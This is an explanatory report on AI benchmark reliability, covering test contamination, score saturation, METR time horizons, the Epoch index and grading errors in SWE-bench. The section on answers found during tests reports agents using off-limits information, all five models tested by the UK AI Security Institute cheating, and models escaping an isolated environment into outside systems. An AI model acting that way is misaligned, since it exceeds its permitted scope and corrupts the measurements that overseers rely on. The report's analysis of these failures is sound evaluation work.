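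A date split compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. A drop suggests that the model remembers the older questions, although the later ones may be harder. LiveCodeBench, which keeps collecting programming-contest problems, has shown such drops. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) found that the result depends heavily on how the questions are written. The study used a model to write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers, and eight models scored slightly higher on questions from papers published after their cutoff dates. On a test of filling in words blanked out of abstracts from the same collection, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on the later papers. Rewording LiveCodeBench's problems without changing their solutions removed the clear drop on that benchmark.

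The absence of a drop in scores on problems published after a model's training cutoff is weak evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated. *InteractBench* (2026) reports no sudden drop for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on its own programming problems. However, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a developer may have had private access to material before its public date, so some problems counted as new could have been in the training data.

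Testers can also reword a question or change its numbers so that a memorized answer no longer fits. This can accidentally make the question harder, and it can miss contamination because a model may still match the new version to the original.

### GSM1k, a twin of an old test

The most careful check is to write a completely new test that matches the old one. The new test has to be equally hard, or a lower score may only reflect the added difficulty, as it did on the re-collected ImageNet.

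GSM8k is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a comparable set of 1,205 problems that people wrote without using language models. The new problems matched the old ones in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new ones were not harder.

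Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new matched test than on GSM8k. Most Phi and Mistral models scored lower, whatever their size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8k's exact text tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

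The leading developers may have filtered their data better, or their models may have been good enough to solve the problems anyway. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. If they are right, contamination inflated the scores of weaker models most and made the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it was.

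### Planting the answers on purpose

Detecting a leak does not show how much it changed the score, but researchers can measure the effect by planting a leak themselves. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text containing up to 3,162 added copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero. Their largest model had 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the 100-copy threshold may not apply to commercial models.

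*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used larger models and tasks that nobody could solve by reasoning. Each of 2,048 small programming tasks had a code and four options, and a private list determined which option was right for that code. One copy of a model trained on the answers to half the tasks and another copy on the answers to the rest, so every task was tested both with and without exposure. Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, as guessing would. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, so the models still got most of the leaked tasks wrong even though each training record appeared 32 times.

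The gain in *LeakScale* persisted after the tasks were reworded, unlike the gain on MATH. One likely reason is that the reworded tasks still depended on the same codes, which the models could recognize.

Contamination can even raise scores on questions that never leaked. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for problems that matched test problems in substance but not in wording. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces programming test. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these matches. The data also contained exact copies of about half of a logic-puzzle test on which Olmo's developers had reported results, an error they have since fixed.

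Spiesberger and colleagues then trained models on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Scores rose by about 20 points on both halves. They estimated that such items naturally make up four in every 10,000 training examples, and at that rate scores on the half left out of training rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly did not improve, so the models had become better at MuSR's kind of question but not much better at reasoning in general. But the estimated rate came from other benchmarks, and the search had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's data. The main comparison test for MuSR was also so hard that the model scored near chance, so it was a poor way to detect wider improvement.

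### Answers found during the test

Models that work as agents can search files and often the web, so they can find test answers even if their training data contained none. NIST calls this solution contamination when an agent uses information that the test designers did not intend it to have and that it would not have in the real situation. For example, agents have found the fixes for SWE-bench tasks in the projects' records.

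Whether this kind of leak occurs depends on the run as well as the benchmark. With web access, a model may find an answer that it would otherwise have to work out. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, therefore argue that testers have to check the record of what the model did in each run and report whether a leak occurred. Cutting off internet access helps but doesn't guarantee that a model will stay offline. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and into outside systems.

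Using off-limits information is one form of cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules forbid. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the institute's security tests cheated. The institute used another AI model to read the records and treats the cheating rates as minimums because that model may have missed cases.

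Cheating would leave the ranking intact if every model did it equally often and equally well. If some models cheat more than others, the order can change. Suppose a model would honestly solve a share *p* of the tasks, cheats in a share *c* of runs regardless of the task, and always succeeds when it cheats. Its score is

$$S = p + c(1-p)$$

If every attempt to cheat succeeds, a model that cheats in 1% of runs and solves 60% of the rest scores 60.4%. A model that cheats in 10% of runs and solves 57% of the rest scores higher, at 61.3%. A model that cheats in 65% of runs would beat both even if it could solve nothing without cheating. In practice the effect would be smaller, because some attempts to cheat fail.

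Counting cheated runs as failures distorts the scores in the other direction. The first two models would then score 59.4% and 51.3%, a gap of 8.1 points when the real gap is three. To measure ability, it is better to close the loophole and rerun the test.

### Secret and constantly renewed tests

An obvious response to contamination is to keep the questions secret. GSM1k's makers did this, but they still had to send the questions to the companies' servers to test commercial models. They held back a few extra problems in case of a leak.

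Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test secret prevents only direct leaks of its questions. A medical question may be based on a published case report that was in the model's training data. If a question asks for a forecast, the model may have trained on news of the outcome. A new question may also follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can answer it without the reasoning the test is meant to measure.

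Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Researchers had HumanEval's problems and unit tests, so they could show that the tests were too lenient. While studying MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues found a fault in a widely used scoring program that gave the benchmark's own correct solutions only about 70%. They could trace and fix it because the code and the solutions were public. With a secret test, everyone has to trust its owner to find such errors and to treat competing developers equally.

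Another approach is to keep replacing the questions. *Proof of Time* (2026) describes "live" benchmarks that collect new questions and score them by objective rules. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench work this way. Their makers can publish old questions for inspection, but later models can train on them, so each batch stays clean only for a while. If the new batch is harder, a lower score may not mean a worse model, and evaluators have to run older models on the new questions to compare them with newer ones. Some benchmark makers go further and collect questions that current models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

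GSM1k's makers kept the test secret but promised to publish all of it in June 2025, or earlier if three open models from different families reached 95%. This would let outsiders check the questions, but only after the scores had served their purpose.

Hardt accepts that models have prepared for a test and proposes training them all on the same task-specific data before scoring them. A model that had practiced more would then lose much of its advantage. This suits researchers comparing open models. It is harder with commercial models because their owners would have to allow the extra training, and the score would be for a modified model instead of the one customers use.

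## When scores reach the ceiling

Even without leaks, a benchmark can stop being useful because models have become too good at it. It has reached saturation when its scores no longer separate the best models from one another, for example when the top five all get 97 or 98% of the questions right.

Saturation is different from invalidity. Every pocket calculator gets full marks on a test of two-digit addition because it can do the task, so the test is saturated but still valid. An invalid test can keep separating models for years. For example, a test that gave higher marks to longer answers would keep ranking models by answer length.

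*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest the test allows. It uses the term stagnation for scores that bunch together well below that level. This may happen because the models all lack the same skill, or because the grader rejects correct answers, as happened with SWE-bench. A stagnated test can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives.

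### The smallest difference a test can detect

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the tasks its makers could have written, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* tasks right, the typical size of this sampling error is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. When two models with such scores are tested on separate sets of 500 tasks, both scores contain an error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 2.5 points. By the usual 95% rule, the scores must differ by about 5 points (1.96 × 2.5) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Halving that threshold would take four times as many tasks.

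If both models take the same tasks, comparing them task by task is much sharper. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, cannot show which is better. Suppose model A solves 410 of the 500 tasks and model B solves 400. A lead of 2 points looks like nothing if one knows only the totals. But suppose the models disagree on just 20 tasks, with A solving 15 of them and B the other 5. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would come up only about 4% of the time. With *a* tasks solved only by A and *b* only by B, the standard error of the difference is

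$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a + b - \frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

That is 0.9 points here, less than half of A's lead. The method works because similar models tend to fail on the same tasks. If A's successes were independent of B's, their results would differ on about 154 tasks and the standard error would be 2.5 points again.

Researchers often compare benchmark results without using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used either.

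As scores approach 100%, the standard error shrinks, but the room left above the score shrinks faster. Measured in standard errors, that room is

$$\frac{1-p}{\text{SE}} = \sqrt{\frac{n(1-p)}{p}}$$

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a model that scores 80% is 11 standard errors below a perfect score, while a model that scores 98% is only about 3 below. Several models with distinguishable scores can therefore fit above 80%, but hardly any can fit above 98%.

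*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) relays advice from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, that the best models should score between 0.1 and 10% on a new benchmark. By this standard, a benchmark that starts at 80% is already too close to its ceiling to be useful. A very low starting score leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a model with a 0.1% success rate will usually solve none of 500 tasks, so the test cannot yet distinguish it from a much worse model.

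### MMLU's answer key and its successors

Mistakes in the answer key put the ceiling below 100%. If a share *e* of the questions has a wrong answer in the key, and the model never happens to give that wrong answer, then

$$\text{score} = (1 - e) \times \text{true accuracy}$$

Lee reports that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model that knew everything would score about 93.5%, or perhaps slightly more with luck on ambiguous questions. A score of 98% would be better evidence that the model had memorized the answer key than that it knew more.

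MMLU's questions cover subjects including history, genetics and international law, and random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the benchmark appeared in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. AI companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores.

Lee suggests that differences among the leading models, which had all scored between 88 and 93% since 2024, could be random noise. Sampling error alone cannot explain them. With 14,042 questions, the standard error of the 1.5-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is less than 0.4 points, even without comparing the models question by question. The faulty questions are a better reason for doubt, because the gap amounts to about 210 questions and about 900 have errors. On some of those, a model gains a point by giving the same wrong answer as the key. Differences in how companies word the prompt could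 matter too, and adding more questions of the same quality would not fix either problem.

MMLU had itself replaced earlier tests that became too easy for models. GLUE, from 2018, combined nine language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Within little more than a year, models had passed the score of non-expert people, and researchers released SuperGLUE, with harder tasks. Models passed its human score in early 2021. A test can still distinguish between models that score above the human level, but on both of these tests the human score was already high, which left little room for further improvement.

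MMLU-Pro, released in 2024 as a successor to MMLU, has harder questions and up to ten answer choices instead of four, which lowers the score for guessing from 25% to about 10%. GPT-4o had the top score when the benchmark launched, at about 73%. By the end of 2025 the leading models scored about 90%, close to the MMLU scores at the time companies stopped reporting them. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, helped write a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. The top score on it was 13.4% when the exam came out in early 2025 and 44.7% in April 2026.

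### Sixty benchmarks compared

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues collected 60 text-only benchmarks. Most came from the reports that large AI developers publish with their models, and the researchers added others to cover types of test that were missing. For each benchmark they took the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, and calculated a saturation index:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad \text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

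The index is close to 1 when the gap between first and fifth place is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. The error formula is the usual one except that it divides by √*n* instead of *n*. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the researchers made this change so that size alone would not make the largest ones look unsaturated.

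This choice has a large effect. Suppose the best model scores 85% and the fifth 80% on 500 questions. The index is then 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With *n* in the formula, it would be 0.01. In the study, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7. When the researchers switched to *n*, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, although their order changed little. So the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

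The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models bunched at 30% would raise the index as much as five bunched at 70%, so some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated rather than saturated.

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | all 60 | larger tests were less saturated |
| Age | all 60 | older tests were somewhat more saturated |
| Secret questions | 4 private, 56 public | no clear difference |
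| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple-choice), 31 open-ended | no clear difference |
| Questions built from templates | 14 with, 46 without | no significant difference |
| Language | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | multilingual tests were less saturated, but also younger |
| Who wrote the questions | experts, crowd workers or software | expert-written tests were less saturated at similar ages |

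The result for size comes partly from the formula, in which more questions give a smaller error and so a lower index, even if the scores are the same. Age on its own has only a weak link with saturation. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, and the trend was not statistically significant. But when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, age and size had the most consistent effects.

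They conclude that benchmark makers should not rely on secrecy to prevent saturation. Four private benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy has no effect. The conclusion is still reasonable, because even if secrecy protects a test from leaks, models can reach the ceiling by getting better at the task.

### METR's time horizon

Scores on MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam have no common unit, so they cannot show how much harder the newer test is. METR's time horizon uses human working time as the unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 2-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

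METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model try each task six times, and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The curve can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

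where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *β* = 1 and a horizon of 12 hours, the model succeeds on 80% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The averages hide a lot of variation. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of about that length it always solved a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

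METR can locate the horizon precisely only if the suite has enough tasks on both sides of it. By early 2026 it did not, because the longest tasks took people about 30 hours and there were few of them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which left little to limit its estimate from above, so the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. Saturation therefore made the estimate less certain, whereas on an ordinary benchmark it squeezes the scores together.

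Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed older ones less. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The remedy is to add longer tasks, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs, either. METR had already enlarged the suite in January 2026, but described even that version as nearly saturated in its February progress report (METR, 2026).

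On November 20, 2026, METR released new estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports estimates that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. In April, Lee had extrapolated from the older trend that models would reach week-long tasks some time in 2027.

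The new suite also has tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A single horizon for software tasks is therefore a poor measure of a model's progress in this kind of work.

All these estimates depend on the human times, which are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took account of failed human attempts and of tasks that only one or two people had tried. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that changes all horizons by the same factor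 doesn't affect the trend. METR may have had stronger people working on the harder tasks, which could change the trend, but this hasn't been tested.

A steady doubling time also doesn't mean models improve by equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with each doubling of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

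### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is informative about models for only a short time, between scores near zero and scores near the ceiling. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by joining many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025):

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

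Here *C*ₘ is the capability of model *m*, *D*_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α*_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. No model has to be tested on every benchmark, as long as enough models have been tested on more than one.

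Suppose there are two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both with *α* = 1, and set the difficulty of Easy at 0. Three models have these scores, with the formula's predictions in brackets:

| Model | Easy | Hard | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Fir | (95%) | 50% | 3 |
| Oak | (98%) | 73% | 4 |

Elm's 73% on Easy gives it a capability of 1, because σ(1) is 0.73. Its 12% on Hard puts Hard's difficulty 2 units higher, at 3. Fir's 50% on Hard then gives Fir a capability of 3, and Oak's 73% gives Oak 4. Because Elm took both tests, the other two can be placed on the same scale. Oak scores 23 points higher than Fir on Hard but would score only 3 points higher on Easy, which has nearly saturated.

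The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch originally fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

If the formula holds, a ten-point gain anywhere on the scale means the same improvement in the odds of success on a given benchmark, but not necessarily the same improvement in real work. A small rise in reliability makes a model usable for the first time in some jobs, while in others even a large rise changes nothing. Combining benchmarks also does not remove a fault that most of them share, such as a bias toward neat tasks with answers that a program can check.

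A single score also doesn't show how much a model's performance varies across tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents completed different kinds of research work on their own: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Epoch staff tried six models on real tasks from their own work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the index. Even a correct ranking would not have shown that the top models fell short of that standard.

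Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap in hours. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, doubled with about every five points on the index. Horizons calculated from this relationship were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI, which Naam puts at 16 minutes after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools. They were 41 times as long as Google's, which Naam puts at 9 minutes.

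These figures aren't directly comparable, because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while a company's own researchers know theirs well and might finish the same task in as little as a tenth of the time. Even if familiarity accounted for a factor of ten, the horizons from the index would still be three to four times too long.

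## When the grader is wrong or too narrow: SWE-bench and its successors

MMLU's answer key lists one right letter for each question. A programming task usually has many right answers, so its grader has to accept correct solutions that nobody wrote down in advance. It can therefore pass a wrong answer (a false pass) or reject a right one (a false fail). Both errors have distorted scores on SWE-bench and its successors.

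### From a bug report to a graded task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from tasks meant to be closer to a programmer's job than HumanEval's short functions. The tasks come from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature describes it in a post called an issue. Someone then submits a code change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge or send back. Contributors often include tests in the pull request to show that the change works.

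Each SWE-bench task comes from a merged pull request. The issue it resolved is the question, the code before the change is the starting point, and the contributor's tests are the grader. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files. They then ran the tests before and after applying each fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing.

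The model gets the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove, without seeing the tests. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. It also runs tests that already passed before the fix, typically about 50, to check that the patch has not broken anything. The model gets credit only if every test passes. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues, or 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that needed editing.

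Contributors wrote these tests to check one fix, and the maintainers they wrote them for could also read the code. In about 60% of the tasks, the fix turned only one test from failing to passing, and a single test can easily miss part of a problem. A test can also depend on a name or wording that the contributor happened to choose.

OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks in 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how professional developers screened the tasks for suitable tests and clear descriptions. The resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks, 196 of which could be fixed in less than 15 minutes. Announcements of new models soon routinely included scores on it.

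### How grading errors change a score

Let *p* be the share of tasks that a model really solves, *s* the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

$$\text{observed pass rate} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

A perfect grader has *s* = 1 and *f* = 0. The table shows what happens when *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.2.

| Tasks really solved | From right answers | From wrong answers | Observed pass rate |
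|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 16% | 32% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% | 8% | 56% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 68% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

Grading errors make weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. If the old model actually solves 60% of the tasks and the new one solves 80%, their scores are 56% and 68%, so a gain of 20 points looks like 12. The measured gain is always the true gain multiplied by *s* − *f*, here 0.6, so the scores understate progress.

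These errors do not change the ranking as long as *s* and *f* are the same for every model and *s* is larger than *f*. But *s* can easily differ between models. A model that has memorized the original fix will tend to use the names that the tests require. For example, such a model might solve 70% of the tasks and have 95% of its right answers accepted (*s* = 0.95), while a better model solves 80% in its own way and has 75% of its right answers accepted (*s* = 0.75). If the grader also accepts 20% of each model's wrong answers (*f* = 0.2), the first model scores 72.5% and the second 64%.

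Anyone who knew *s* and *f* could calculate *p* from the score. But to estimate *s* and *f*, someone has to judge a sample of solutions by a better method than the tests, which usually means paying experienced programmers to read code.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

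They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and would reject many working solutions. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults. Three developers had independently reviewed each task in 2024 and approved it, so this kind of flaw is hard to see.

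One of the overly strict tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user had asked for its diagrams to show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The contributor who made this change wrote a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the tests import the function by name, so they crash on any solution that lacks it. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three issues, but the benchmark's description covers only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

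The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. The tests for those tasks cannot be rejecting most right answers, or o3 would have failed more often. But tests that accept wrong answers would mostly be among those 362, because models pass them easily. The audit is therefore good evidence that tests for the hard tasks accepted too few right answers (*s* was too low), but almost no evidence about how often tests accept wrong ones (*f*).

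If the 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then looked for the same kind of memorization in GPT-5.2 and two other companies' models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, fix and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw details of the task out of the models. Because GPT-5 knew the answers, another model checked that it had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Claude quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini produced a task's description and exact fix from its identification number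 alone. The published examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to each model's score.

These leaks help a model more when the tests are strict. A model that remembers the fix has little advantage over one that can work it out if the test accepts any working solution, but when the test requires the name `get_annotation`, remembering it may be the only reliable way to pass. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and it stopped reporting the scores.

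### Asking the maintainers

OpenAI's audit dealt mainly with right answers that the tests reject. In March 2026 METR published a study of the opposite problem, wrong answers that the tests accept. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and gave them 296 patches written by five AI models. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they would review real pull requests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

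Maintainers do not always agree with one another or with their own past decisions. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers would merge only 68% of these fixes, so METR divided every model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the human baseline, which is considerable because the baseline rests on only 47 patches. If the true baseline were 55% or 81%, roughly the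 ends of its 95% range, the gap would be 16 or 30 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size is less certain than the standard error implies.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, so they were false passes in the strict sense. Others worked, as the tests indicated, but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not check. METR found a similar gap when it counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so finishing touches alone do not explain the gap.

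The choice of grader also greatly affects time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when tests judged its work, but on tasks of only about 8 minutes when maintainers judged it.

METR found only weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores. The estimated difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

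METR also warns against treating the level as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and can revise. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they usually rely on, and they may have recognized some of the old human fixes. METR was lenient to the models in one respect, telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025.

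METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would merge. This seems to contradict OpenAI, which found flaws in more than half of the tasks it audited. METR's small sample is not enough to explain the difference, because even if the tests wrongly rejected a mergeable patch on 19% of such issues, METR would have had only a 2.5% chance of finding one or fewer.

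But OpenAI counted tasks whose tests or descriptions could make a working solution fail, while METR counted failed solutions that a maintainer would still have merged. A patch that fails an unfair task may be bad anyway, and one that works but has the "wrong" function name may still be too untidy to merge. OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, whereas METR's sample included failures by weaker models, which fail many fair tasks too. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they weren't a random sample either.

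METR reports that correcting for a false-fail rate of 1 in 27 makes little difference to its results. By the averages above, this would add about 2 points to the maintainers' adjusted score. A rate of 19% would add about 12 points and halve the 24-point gap. The claim that tests overrate the models is therefore fairly safe, but the size of the gap depends on a check of 27 issues.

### SWE-bench Pro spells out what the tests want

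When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) wanted harder tasks that were less likely to leak. They point out that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Pro's reference solutions average 107 lines across four files.

SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The 731 public tasks come from open-source projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues hoped these licences would discourage companies from training on the tasks. Another 858 tasks from similar projects are secret, as are 276 from the private code of startups that worked with Scale.

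To avoid failing models unfairly, people rewrote each issue to give more information and added a list of requirements based on the tests. They also named any new functions that the tests would call, so a model could not fail for not guessing a name like `get_annotation`. One task is to make Google Books a source of data for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements give the name of the new function, the file it belongs in, and what to do if Google returns more than one book.

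Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to false fails, and many of the lost passes must have been working solutions with the wrong names. But the requirements also settle design questions that a programmer would otherwise have to think through, so some of the fall probably occurred because the tasks became harder. The additions reduced false fails but also narrowed what Pro measures. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that it tests whether a model can carry out a detailed specification rather than whether it can resolve an unclear one.

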